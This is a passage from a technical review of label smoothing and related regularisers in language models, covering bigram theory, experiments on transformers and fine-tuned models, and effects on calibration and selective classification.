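| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 96% | 0.40 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.017 | 83% | 0.08 |
| 25,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 50% | 0.016 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 2% | 0.0006 |

A fixed weight helps too little when the context is rare and slightly hurts predictions when it is very common. Label smoothing has a fixed weight and also a poor s, the uniform distribution. With a large vocabulary and ε = 0.1, mixing in the uniform distribution adds up to 0.105 nats of loss at any n. With K = 1,000, using the counts alone adds less than that after about 4,700 occurrences of the context.

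The guarantees are loose. For a uniform s, Balasundaram and colleagues prove that no estimator can beat the guarantee by more than a constant factor, but that factor is large. At 25,000 occurrences, the guarantee is 0.02 nats and their lower bound is about 0.000006 nats.

In practice s also has to be estimated from counts, such as those of a word with a similar meaning. Their bound for that case adds ln 2 (about 0.69) to Δ, plus a term for the sparsity of the similar word's counts. The context's own counts then have the better guarantee once the context has occurred about 700 times. The extra 0.69 comes from the proof technique, not the method, because with unlimited data on the similar word the true loss would be just Δ.

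### Large corpora and rare contexts

In a corpus of N tokens, a context that occurs n times has a weight of n/N, so it adds (n/N)·(K−1)/(2n) = (K−1)/(2N) to the average loss. Every well-sampled context adds the same amount, however common it is. A bigram model with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 contexts, which together add about 0.05 nats per token with 10 million training tokens and 0.0005 with a billion. With two tokens of context there are a million contexts, and the total is still about 0.5 nats per token with a billion training tokens.

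A larger corpus therefore makes smoothing unnecessary for short contexts, but longer contexts remain sparse. Real contexts also differ in how many tokens can follow them. If only 100 tokens can follow a context and s is 0.5 nats from the true distribution, the counts have the better guarantee after about 100 occurrences.

These calculations treat each context separately, but a neural network pools evidence from similar contexts. For a network, the theory suggests only that smoothing should help most where related evidence is scarce.

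Balasundaram and colleagues tested semantic smoothing on bigram models of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. These are the approximate perplexities:

| Model | Without similar words | With 50 similar words |
|---|---|---|
| Add-λ, λ = 0.003, whole words | 700 | 520 |
| Kneser–Ney, whole words | 310 | 295 |
| Add-λ, λ = 0.003, GPT-2 tokens | 240 | just under 200 |
| Kneser–Ney, GPT-2 tokens | 164 | 160 |

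Perplexities for whole words and GPT-2 tokens are not comparable because the units differ. Adding information from similar words helped most where the starting model was poor. Switching from add-λ to Kneser–Ney helped more than adding similar-word information to add-λ, so that information did not replace a good estimate of rare sequences. A bigram table fitted to the test text itself would have a perplexity of 33.5 on whole words, which no model trained on other text can be expected to reach. Balasundaram and colleagues did not tune their settings for the lowest perplexity.

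In a synthetic test, the method beat Kneser–Ney and came close to the best possible perplexity even with little training data. But the test was designed to suit the method, since the artificial language had 100 words and only ten different next-word distributions, each shared by ten words.

### N-gram smoothing in a small transformer

Malagutti and colleagues tested whether classical smoothing also helps a transformer. They trained a model with 58 million parameters on WikiText-2, a smaller Wikipedia corpus with 2.4 million training tokens and a vocabulary of 16,932. With about 24 parameters per training token, the model was at serious risk of overfitting. They also trained a translation model with 39 million parameters on 160,000 German–English sentence pairs from IWSLT-14, a set of translated talks.

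Each smoothing method supplied a bigram distribution for the two-weight penalty described earlier. They chose the weights on validation data, then trained the best setting of each method with five random seeds. The table gives averages and standard errors on test data:

| Method | WikiText-2 perplexity (lower is better) | IWSLT-14 BLEU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 147.1 ± 0.3 | 32.86 ± 0.04 |
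| Add-λ | 142.1 ± 0.7 | 33.23 ± 0.03 |
| Good–Turing | 141.9 ± 0.7 | 33.37 ± 0.01 |
| Katz | 142.7 ± 0.5 | 33.23 ± 0.02 |
| Kneser–Ney | 142.3 ± 0.3 | 33.38 ± 0.03 |
| Jelinek–Mercer | 137.4 ± 0.4 | 33.67 ± 0.05 |

Every method beat the unsmoothed model on both tasks by more than the variation between seeds. Add-λ lowered the loss by 0.035 nats per token, a 3.4% reduction in perplexity, and Jelinek–Mercer lowered it by 0.068 nats per token, a 6.6% reduction.

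Only Jelinek–Mercer clearly stood out. The other four methods had perplexities within one point of each other on WikiText-2, although Kneser–Ney is far better than add-λ in a count-based model. The network may already learn most of the information a good bigram model could provide. In tests on the best run of each method, Good–Turing and Jelinek–Mercer predicted significantly better than add-λ, but only Jelinek–Mercer translated significantly better.

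Tuning probably explains part of the gain over no smoothing. Malagutti and colleagues tried 25 combinations of weights for each smoothing method. Add-λ, Katz and Jelinek–Mercer each had a further setting with three values, so they had 75 combinations each, and the total was 275 per task. They did no comparable search for the unsmoothed model and fixed dropout at 0.1 for language modelling. Stronger dropout might have helped a network this large relative to its data, which would have narrowed the gap. The comparison between add-λ and Jelinek–Mercer is fairer because both had 75 combinations.

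The add-λ row is also not a strong baseline for label smoothing. It has three tuned weights instead of the usual single ε, and it gained only 0.37 BLEU over no smoothing. Meister and colleagues gained 1.2 BLEU on IWSLT German–English with ordinary label smoothing at ε = 0.1, more than the 0.81 that Jelinek–Mercer gained here. The comparison is rough because the two studies had different models and baselines, but it suggests that the translation results don't show that n-gram smoothing beats well-tuned label smoothing.

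Gains were smaller in a preliminary test on a much larger translation dataset, WMT-14 English–German. BLEU was 26.75 without smoothing, 27.07 with add-λ and 27.35 with Jelinek–Mercer. Jelinek–Mercer's improvement over add-λ was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The theory predicts smaller gains on more data, but the two tests also differed in translation direction, and Malagutti and colleagues reused the weights from IWSLT-14. They suggest that new weights might do better, but warn that the improvement may not justify the extra computation.

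### How perplexity and accuracy can disagree

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, reported that label smoothing with ε = 0.1 worsened perplexity but improved accuracy and BLEU. Malagutti and colleagues found that both perplexity and BLEU improved, though on separate tasks. These results are compatible because label smoothing affects perplexity in two opposing ways.

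If smoothing reduces overfitting, the model ranks the possible next tokens better on new text, which lowers the loss. But matching a smoothed target raises the loss by up to 0.105 nats per token at ε = 0.1. Perplexity improves only if the decrease is larger than the increase.

The best gain in the WikiText-2 experiment was 0.068 nats per token, which would not have offset a 0.105 increase in loss. But the search selected a much weaker penalty. For add-λ, it selected a label-smoothing strength of ε = 0.01, the smallest of the three values tried, which increases the loss by at most 0.01 nats.

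BLEU and accuracy don't include this cost. They depend on which tokens the model ranks highest, and mixing in the uniform distribution does not change the ranking. For example, suppose a text has ten tokens, nine easy and one hard:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct token, nine easy positions | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probability of the correct token, hard position | 0.20 | 0.30 |
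| Probability of its strongest rival, hard position | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Tokens ranked correctly | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perplexity | 1.23 | 1.29 |

Model B makes no mistakes but has the higher perplexity because it is less confident in its correct predictions at nine positions.

Perplexity is therefore the right measure if the probabilities themselves matter, as when a system compares texts by likelihood or samples from the model, while accuracy is more relevant if the system always outputs its best guess. Subtracting the uniform part before computing perplexity would separate the effect of better ranking from that of lower confidence, as long as the subtraction left no correct token with zero probability.

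### Fine-tuning tests in 2026

Studies of supervised fine-tuning usually report accuracy on test questions. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,046 examples of a tool-use task, where the model must name the right software tool and fill in its inputs. They tested label smoothing with ε values of 0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. Smoothing improved on ordinary fine-tuning by at most about three points, and some values of ε did worse than no smoothing.

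The test set had only 97 questions, so a difference of three points is about three questions. At an accuracy of about 61%, the standard error from the choice of questions is about five points. Taking the best of five values on the same questions would also overstate the gain. The test therefore shows no reliable effect in either direction. Zhu and colleagues' own method, in which a copy of the model that has seen the answer supplies the targets, averaged 66.7% over five seeds, against 61.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. They did not repeat the label-smoothing runs with other seeds.

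A second study has more test questions and five seeds per method. Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026), in *Soft Teacher Forcing*, fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a small open model, on four sets of mathematics problems with worked solutions. With label smoothing at ε = 0.1, they smoothed every token of the response, both the reasoning and the final answer, but not the question, which was not part of the loss. The model answered by greedy decoding. The table gives average accuracy and standard deviation across seeds:

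| Test set | Questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | Label smoothing | Soft Teacher Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 44.7% ± 0.9 | 41.5% ± 0.4 | 49.3% ± 0.6 |
| MATH | 500 | 14.4% ± 0.9 | 15.2% ± 1.1 | 16.2% ± 1.3 |
| MathQA | 2,985 | 59.9% ± 0.8 | 59.7% ± 0.9 | 61.5% ± 1.0 |
| AQuA | 254 | 38.2% ± 4.3 | 39.1% ± 2.2 | 42.1% ± 2.0 |

Label smoothing scored higher on MATH and AQuA and lower on GSM8K and MathQA. Only the 3.2-point drop on GSM8K is large compared with the variation between seeds. The network must have learned a worse ranking of tokens there, because greedy decoding ignores the uniform part of the prediction and so random tokens in the output cannot explain the drop. Fahes and colleagues tuned the number of training steps for each method but tried only one ε, so a smaller value might have avoided the drop.

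Their own method softens the input instead of the target. A first pass through the correct text gives the model's prediction at each position. A second pass mixes each response token's embedding with the embeddings of the tokens the model predicted there, weighted by their probabilities. The weight on the predictions is random, usually close to 0 or 1, and the target remains the correct token. This resembles the input noising described earlier, but uses the model's predictions instead of random words.

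Softening the input improved average accuracy on all four test sets, although the gain on MathQA was borderline (p = 0.058). Adding random Gaussian noise to the embeddings helped less, gaining at most 0.9 points on GSM8K and nothing on MATH. Softening makes each training step take 42% longer because it requires an extra pass. Fahes and colleagues tested it only on mathematics and on models of up to 9 billion parameters.

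Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned models with ε = 0.1 and report that label smoothing preserved accuracy on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, which are multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, common sense and school science. These tests only require the model to rank a few given options, so they are less likely than GSM8K to reveal damage to long reasoning.

### Entropy penalties and practice in pretraining

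Evidence on smoothing during pretraining is limited. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) trained four copies of Pythia-410M (410 million parameters) from scratch on about 8 billion tokens of varied text. The loss included the confidence penalty of Pereyra and colleagues, which rewards high entropy with weight β. Mahapatra measured perplexity on 10 million held-out tokens.

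The table also gives the best possible prediction under this loss for a context with only one possible next token, from the one-hot formula with a vocabulary of 50,000:

| β | Held-out perplexity | Optimal probability of the only possible token | Distinct four-word sequences in generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.4 | 100% | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 53.6 | 81% | 0.41 |
| 1 | 239.3 | 11% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 786.5 | 3% | 0.80 |

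At β = 5 the loss per token was 2.8 nats higher than without the penalty. The increase is this large because, according to the formula, a model that fully met the objective would give a probability of only 3% even to a next word that was certain to occur.

Mahapatra nevertheless calls β = 5 the best overall setting, attributes the higher perplexity to greater diversity rather than lower quality, and concludes that perplexity is decoupled from the quality of generated text. The evidence does not support this, because neither people nor another model rated the quality of the text. The share of distinct four-word sequences rises with β, but a string of random words would score close to 1. Self-BLEU, another diversity measure on which lower scores mean more varied text, was worse at β = 5 (0.267) than without the penalty (0.232).

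The main argument for β = 5 is about style. Mahapatra counted 24 features, such as semicolons, bullet points and the word "landscape", in 1,000 generated texts per model and divided each count by the feature's frequency in human text, so a ratio of 1 is a perfect match. The reported average ratio is 0.63 without the penalty and 0.78 at β = 5, which would put the penalised model closer to human text.

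Averaging the paper's figures for individual features gives about 1.09 without the penalty and 0.64 at β = 5 instead of these averages, which reverses the conclusion. An average of ratios is also a poor measure, because a feature that is far too common can cancel out several that are missing. The average distance of the ratios from 1 avoids this problem. It is 1.68 without the penalty and 1.05 with it, which favours the penalty. But nearly all the difference comes from "landscape", which the unpenalised model used 19 times as often as human writers. If that word is excluded, the distances are 0.97 without the penalty and 0.99 with it.

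Mahapatra also reports that the penalised model is 97 to 98% closer to human style than three commercial models. Most of that advantage does not come from the penalty, because the unpenalised model was already about 95 to 97% closer by the same measure. The commercial models answered the prompts as assistants, often with headings and lists, which are rare in the human text used for comparison. The experiment does show that a strong entropy reward in pretraining badly damages prediction. Even β = 0.1 raised perplexity by 11%, though there was only one run at each setting.

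Label smoothing remains common in machine translation. Malagutti and colleagues cite *No Language Left Behind*, a 2022 translation project by Meta, as an example. Fahes and colleagues describe the standard pretraining objective for general language models as the negative log-likelihood of every token, with no smoothing term. They don't survey training runs, so some developers may still smooth their targets. None of these experiments tests label smoothing in a large pretraining run.

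There is reason to expect little benefit from smoothing in Mahapatra's model. The WikiText-2 model had 24 parameters per training token and could memorise its data. Mahapatra's model had about 20 training tokens per parameter and passed over them roughly three times, so it had much less room to overfit. Smoothing therefore has less overfitting to correct, but a fixed ε does the same harm.

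## Effects on calibration

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right. Label smoothing lowers the probability of the model's best guess, which improves calibration if the model was overconfident and damages it otherwise. Pretrained language models are usually well calibrated, so smoothing has little to correct. Fine-tuning often makes them overconfident, and label smoothing then typically halves the calibration error on multiple-choice tests. The evidence on free-form answers is much weaker. Smoothing can also make a model's probabilities less useful for separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

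### Confidence in a token and in an answer

The confidence of a next-token prediction is the probability of the most likely token. In the standard example from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), a calibrated model should be right on about 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8. The same definition works for a multiple-choice question, because the whole answer is one token, the letter of the chosen option.

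A free-form answer has no single token whose probability can serve as the model's confidence. A model asked for the capital of France may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and each wording has its own probability. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore draw 50 answers to each question and group those with the same meaning, using a second language model where simple text matching is not enough. They take the fraction of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence.

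Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the mismatch in one number. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Here is a made-up case with twenty answers:

| Answers in the bin | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Confidence × 0.9 | New gap |
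|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.675 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.855 | 0.055 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.083 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.11. The last two columns show the effect of label smoothing with ε = 0.1 if it only multiplies each confidence by 0.9. (It also adds ε/K, which is negligible for a large vocabulary.) The ECE falls to 0.03.

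### Why smoothing should spoil a good model

With unlimited data, maximum likelihood recovers the true distribution p, which is calibrated by definition. Label smoothing recovers (1−ε)p + εu instead, so at ε = 0.1 the model learns a probability of about 0.855 for a token whose true probability is 0.95. If the answers in the table had been right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time, smoothing would have raised the ECE from zero to 0.08. In general, if a perfectly calibrated model learns the smoothed target instead, its ECE rises from zero to about ε times its average confidence.

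Smoothing improves calibration only where the model is overconfident by more than about half the amount that smoothing subtracts from its confidence. For example, if smoothing lowers a confidence of 0.95 by about 0.10, calibration improves only if accuracy is below about 0.90.

An imperfect model can still be calibrated, and the rescaling argument from the discussion of false statements also applies to confidence. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, lowering the probability of its preferred answer to 60% would reduce the loss by 0.023 nats per answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment that depends only on the confidence lowers the loss. They then assume that pretraining finds such easy improvements.

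The experiments support the argument for pretrained models. In more than 650 evaluations, on models from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters and four sets of trivia and mathematics questions, nearly all pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, whatever their size. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the one further trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers and no likelihood loss.

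Likelihood training can still produce overconfidence when data are limited, because a network that already fits its training examples keeps widening the gap between its scores for the correct answer and the alternatives. Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer image classifier, whose test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training while its test loss rose. They also found that wider and deeper networks were worse calibrated, and that a stronger penalty on large weights improved calibration. The risk is greater in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because fine-tuning often makes several passes over a fairly small set of examples.

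### Next-token calibration in translation

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, measured the calibration of next-token predictions in an English–German transformer, giving the model the correct previous tokens. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowered the ECE from 0.056 to 0.019. Peters and Martins also found that smoothing improved calibration, on much smaller corpora where the unsmoothed models were less well calibrated. Averaged over their six translation directions, the ECE fell from 0.167 to 0.099 with softmax, and from 0.135 to 0.085 with entmax, an output layer that can give tokens zero probability.

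Likelihood worsened even though ECE improved. In the original transformer paper's figures, which Müller and colleagues reprint, perplexity rose from 4.67 to 4.92, an increase in loss of about 0.05 nats per token. The two measures can disagree because ECE depends only on the model's most likely token, while likelihood also depends on how the model distributes probability among the other tokens.

Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.9 and that token is right 90% of the time. The remaining 0.1 could go to three plausible alternatives or be spread evenly over the whole vocabulary. The ECE is the same either way, but in the second case a sampler draws a random token one time in ten. Peters and Martins note this trade-off and report that smoothing also worsened the problem of empty translations in their softmax models.

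### Fine-tuned language models

Huang and colleagues ran the main test on general-purpose language models. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma2-2B on three public collections of instructions and responses, with and without label smoothing at ε = 0.1, and chose the learning rate by grid search. The tests were MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, the multiple-choice sets on which smoothing preserved accuracy, with five solved examples in each prompt. In each cell, the first figure is without smoothing and the second with it:

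| Fine-tuning set | Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU ECE | HellaSwag ECE | ARC-Easy ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Mistral-7B | 57.9%, 59.0% | 0.134, 0.094 | 0.127, 0.087 | 0.099, 0.071 |
| Alpaca | LLaMA3-8B | 63.8%, 63.6% | 0.113, 0.073 | 0.162, 0.087 | 0.070, 0.037 |
| Alpaca | Gemma2-2B | 52.8%, 53.2% | 0.343, 0.125 | 0.127, 0.087 | 0.131, 0.069 |
| Tulu3 mixture | Mistral-7B | 60.0%, 60.3% | 0.096, 0.028 | 0.044, 0.021 | 0.078, 0.030 |
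| Tulu3 mixture | LLaMA3-8B | 65.1%, 64.6% | 0.050, 0.012 | 0.049, 0.025 | 0.058, 0.035 |
| Tulu3 mixture | Gemma2-2B | 53.3%, 53.1% | 0.341, 0.020 | 0.082, 0.041 | 0.086, 0.029 |
| OpenHermes | Mistral-7B | 60.2%, 60.2% | 0.071, 0.014 | 0.041, 0.021 | 0.066, 0.036 |
| OpenHermes | LLaMA3-8B | 65.4%, 64.6% | 0.038, 0.016 | 0.063, 0.038 | 0.065, 0.041 |
| OpenHermes | Gemma2-2B | 54.1%, 54.2% | 0.353, 0.016 | 0.125, 0.077 | 0.131, 0.038 |

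The ECE fell in all 27 comparisons, and accuracy never fell by more than one percentage point. The HellaSwag results deserve less weight than the others. After fine-tuning on Alpaca or the Tulu3 mixture, accuracy on HellaSwag was only 27 to 38%, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four endings. The Alpaca figures for Gemma2-2B on HellaSwag are also identical to those for Mistral-7B in every reported column, including accuracy, so one set is probably a copying error.

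Smoothing changed what the network learned from the data. Adding a uniform component to the same predictions would only multiply the confidences by about 0.9, which cannot explain gains of this size. After training on the Tulu3 mixture, the unsmoothed Gemma2-2B had an accuracy of 53% and an ECE of 0.341, so its average confidence was about 0.87 if it was overconfident throughout. Reducing that by a tenth would give 0.79 and leave an ECE of about 0.25. The smoothed model's ECE was 0.020, so its average confidence must have dropped to about 0.53.

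A follow-up by the same group looked at other languages. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* covers two translated versions of MMLU, GlobalMMLU in 42 languages with four options per question and MMLU-ProX in 29 languages with up to ten. These are the average ECEs before and after fine-tuning on OpenHermes:

| Model | GlobalMMLU: pretrained | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, ε = 0.1 | MMLU-ProX: pretrained | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, ε = 0.1 |
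|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.171 | 0.087 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.113 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.153 |

On GlobalMMLU, smoothing brought the models back to roughly the calibration they had before fine-tuning. On MMLU-ProX, the gain was large only for Gemma2-2B. Fine-tuning raised confidence even in languages missing from the tuning data. In Yoruba, for instance, the models became more confident without becoming more accurate, and smoothing prevented most of this increase in confidence.

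Smoothing barely changed accuracy in most rows, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU-ProX rose from 25.9% to 35.0%. No other row shows a similar gain, and this one may reflect a bad unsmoothed run.

The multilingual study computed the model's perplexity on each option and normalised the results into a distribution over the options. This normalisation nearly cancels the effect of mixing in a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. If a model gives the four letters probabilities of 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, mixing with ε = 0.1 changes these to about 0.855, 0.027, 0.009 and 0.009, and normalising restores almost exactly the original values. A model that matched the smoothed target perfectly would therefore show almost none of the expected underconfidence on this test.

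The improvement must then come from how the network generalises. The penalty on score differences most likely keeps them small in contexts beyond the training examples, including test questions. This benefits a system that picks among listed options, but it is little evidence of a benefit for free text, where the sampler draws from the whole vocabulary and the uniform part does not cancel.

### Small models with large vocabularies

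When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same data, smoothing clearly improved the calibration of the 8-billion model but helped the two smaller ones much less. They argue that small models with large vocabularies cannot become very confident, which leaves no overconfidence for smoothing to reduce.

The argument rests on the lower bound on entropy described earlier. For a hidden vector of d numbers, the largest possible gap g between the favoured token's score and all the others is about ρ√d, where ρ combines the limits on the output layer's weights and on the entries of the hidden vector. The highest probability the model can give a token is then:

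1 / (1 + (K−1) · e^(−g))

Suppose ρ is such that g is 10 for a hidden size of 2,048. Doubling the hidden size raises g to 14.1, and the highest possible probability changes as follows:

| Hidden size | K = 32,000 | K = 256,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

The value of ρ here is chosen for illustration. How strongly the limit binds in a real model depends on its actual weights.

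Gemma2-2B does not fit this account well. It has a hidden size of 2,304 and a vocabulary of 256,000, yet it was the most overconfident model in the study and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to soft-capping, a feature of the Gemma 2 models that squashes the scores so that none exceeds a fixed limit. They argue that capping lowers the minimum entropy and so allows a small model to develop overconfidence that smoothing can correct.

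By the paper's theorem, the effect should be the opposite. Smaller scores mean a smaller g and a higher minimum entropy, which is how the paper explains why a temperature above 1 reduces confidence. Capping may still have an effect by changing how the model trains, but the bound does not show this.

The bound also applies to probabilities over the whole vocabulary, while a multiple-choice test compares only a few options. For a confidence of 0.9 among four options, the favoured letter needs a score only 3.3 above the other three. A model that could never give any token more than 0.08 of the total probability could still be extremely confident in one of the four options. The observation that smoothing fails in the smallest LLaMA3 models still holds, but vocabulary size is not yet a convincing explanation for it.

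### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence after training by dividing all scores by a constant T before the softmax. Developers choose T to minimise the loss on held-out examples. If four options have scores of 4, 1, 0 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.92 at T = 1 and 0.67 at T = 2. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy cannot change. Guo and colleagues introduced the method under this name and found that adjusting this single number was often as effective as more elaborate corrections.

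Temperature scaling is the natural alternative to label smoothing because it requires only one small fit and no retraining. In the translation model of Müller and colleagues, T = 1.13 reduced the ECE from 0.056 to 0.018, practically the same as the 0.019 with label smoothing. On two image classifiers, temperature scaling gave ECEs of 0.021 and 0.022, against 0.024 and 0.035 with smoothing. The unsmoothed translation model also had a lower loss than the smoothed one at every temperature they tried. However, no temperature raised its BLEU to that of the smoothed model, so calibration explains only part of why smoothing improves translations. Changing the temperature of the smoothed model worsened both its calibration and its BLEU.

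Smoothing also takes more memory and time during training, because the loss depends on the score of every token at every position. For 8,192 tokens and a vocabulary of 256,000, a standard implementation used 28,000 megabytes to compute the loss and its gradients. Huang and colleagues wrote a faster version that needs 1,164 megabytes, which largely removes this drawback.

The weakness of temperature scaling is that a value fitted to one kind of text may be wrong for another. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested four models that had already been through preference training. They fitted the temperature either to multiple-choice questions like those in the test or to general instructions, and applied label smoothing only with the multiple-choice questions. These are the ECEs on the test questions:

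| Model | Untouched | Temperature from general instructions | Temperature from similar questions | Label smoothing on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.050 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.065 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 | 0.190 |

Label smoothing reduced calibration error on three of the four models and slightly raised it on Vicuna-7B. Temperature scaling with a temperature fitted on similar questions beat label smoothing on three models and was close on the other. With a temperature fitted on general instructions, it left two models worse calibrated than no correction.

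Jin and colleagues also report a loss of accuracy that does not appear in the results of Huang and colleagues. On five general tests of language understanding, models fine-tuned with smoothing on multiple-choice questions lost 13.6 to 15.5 percentage points. Models fine-tuned on the same questions with other methods lost at most half a point, so the narrow training data cannot be the whole cause. The two studies use different data and starting models, so smoothing may be safe on broad instruction data and risky on a small specialised set, but neither study tests this.

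A fixed reward for entropy, similar to the confidence penalty, did no better. Training with it on general instructions reduced the ECE of three of the four models but lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 59.8% to 44.2%. Training with it on multiple-choice questions left all four models with an ECE above 0.21. Jin and colleagues propose a more elaborate method, which learns a separate scale and shift for each vocabulary token and selects them for high entropy on held-out inputs. After training with this method on general instructions, all four models had a lower ECE than their untouched versions, but Mistral-7B lost 8 points of accuracy.

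### Free-form answers

In a free-form answer, the uniform part of a smoothed prediction applies at every token. If a model should answer "Paris" with a confidence of 0.9, each answer has five tokens, and the model has fully learned the target with ε = 0.1, only 59% of its samples contain no random token. Clean "Paris" answers then make up about 53% of all samples. The most common answer is still right as often as before, so the model is now badly underconfident. Truncation sampling would remove most of this effect.

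Reasoning step by step before answering can cause underconfidence even without smoothing. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models were underconfident when they reasoned through school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The most common final answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. They argue that a model's answer distribution can't be determined until the reasoning is done, so pretraining could not easily correct the mismatch. Label smoothing would make such a model more underconfident.

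In the one direct test of smoothing on free-form answers, label smoothing made calibration much worse. Jin and colleagues trained models on one set of short factual questions (PopQA), tested them on another (TriviaQA), and measured confidence by grouping sampled answers. The average calibration error was 0.085 for the original models, 0.102 with the entropy reward, 0.067 with their own method and 0.646 with label smoothing. On Vicuna-7B, the smoothed model's error was 1.0, the worst possible value.

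An error of 1.0 requires that, for every question, all samples fall into the same group and that group is wrong. Random tokens cannot produce this error because they would scatter the samples and lower the confidence. The smoothed Vicuna-7B had evidently collapsed into giving uniform wrong output, which points to a failed training run. Jin and colleagues label the row "collapsed" and include it only as a caution. It shows that smoothing can go wrong in this kind of fine-tuning, but not how a working smoothed model would behave.

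For free-form answers, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) fits the temperature to individual tokens by maximising ordinary likelihood. It also considers selective smoothing, a loss that rewards high entropy only at tokens where the model's top guess is wrong and uses ordinary likelihood elsewhere. This is meant to correct overconfident mistakes, whereas label smoothing lowers the correct token's target probability at every position.

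### Losing information about errors and alternatives

A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence is uninformative. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.6 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) reports a case close to this. Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve to the stated confidence, narrowed a Llama model's confidences to between 0.56 and 0.61. The ECE was only 0.021, but the chance that a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one was 48%, slightly worse than chance.

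The ranking matters for a system that should abstain or ask a person when it is unsure, a task known as selective classification. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained image classifiers with several values of ε and found that smoothing consistently made this ranking worse, even when it improved overall accuracy. They evaluated the models on ordinary photographs mixed with sketches, which the models had not trained on, and counted the errors among the 10% of images about which each model was most confident:

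| Model | No smoothing | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.8% | 5.2% | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| ViT-S-16 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 3.9% | 6.0% |

When tested only on ordinary photographs, the smoothed models had to reject nearly all their answers to keep the error rate among accepted answers to 1%.

Label smoothing can make a model worse at abstaining when it is likely to be wrong, even though the mixture (1−ε)p + εu keeps predictions in the same order of confidence. A model that matched the mixture exactly would abstain just as well as before. Xia and colleagues trace the damage to examples that the model has not fitted well. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing adds a downward push on the score of the predicted label equal to ε times its true probability, minus ε/K, where K is the number of labels. Suppose a model gives two predictions the same confidence of 0.8, and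 their true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5. With ε = 0.1 and many labels, the push is about 0.09 on the first and 0.05 on the second. Training therefore lowers confidence more where the model is probably right, which moves likely errors up the confidence ranking.

They also found a fix that needs no retraining. In smoothed models, wrong predictions tend to have a higher top score than right ones with the same probability. Ranking predictions by the top score divided by the norm of the score vector uses this difference, and it recovered most of the lost performance. The fix made little difference to models trained without smoothing. Temperature scaling cannot replace it, because rescaling a single stated confidence does not change how the answers rank.

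It is unclear whether the objection applies to large language models. The explanation depends only on the loss, so it should apply to any network, but the experiments are mostly on images. In the one language test, a small recurrent network classified film reviews as positive or negative. Smoothing lowered its overall error rate and worsened the ranking, but the test used ε = 0.6, six times the usual value. Huang and colleagues report accuracy and calibration for their fine-tuned models but do not measure ranking.

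Müller and colleagues had earlier found that smoothing also removes almost all the information a network's internal representations hold about how much an image resembles other classes, such as how much a poodle looks like some other animal. When they projected the representations onto a plane, they saw that smoothing pulled the examples of each class into a tight cluster, equally far from all the other classes.

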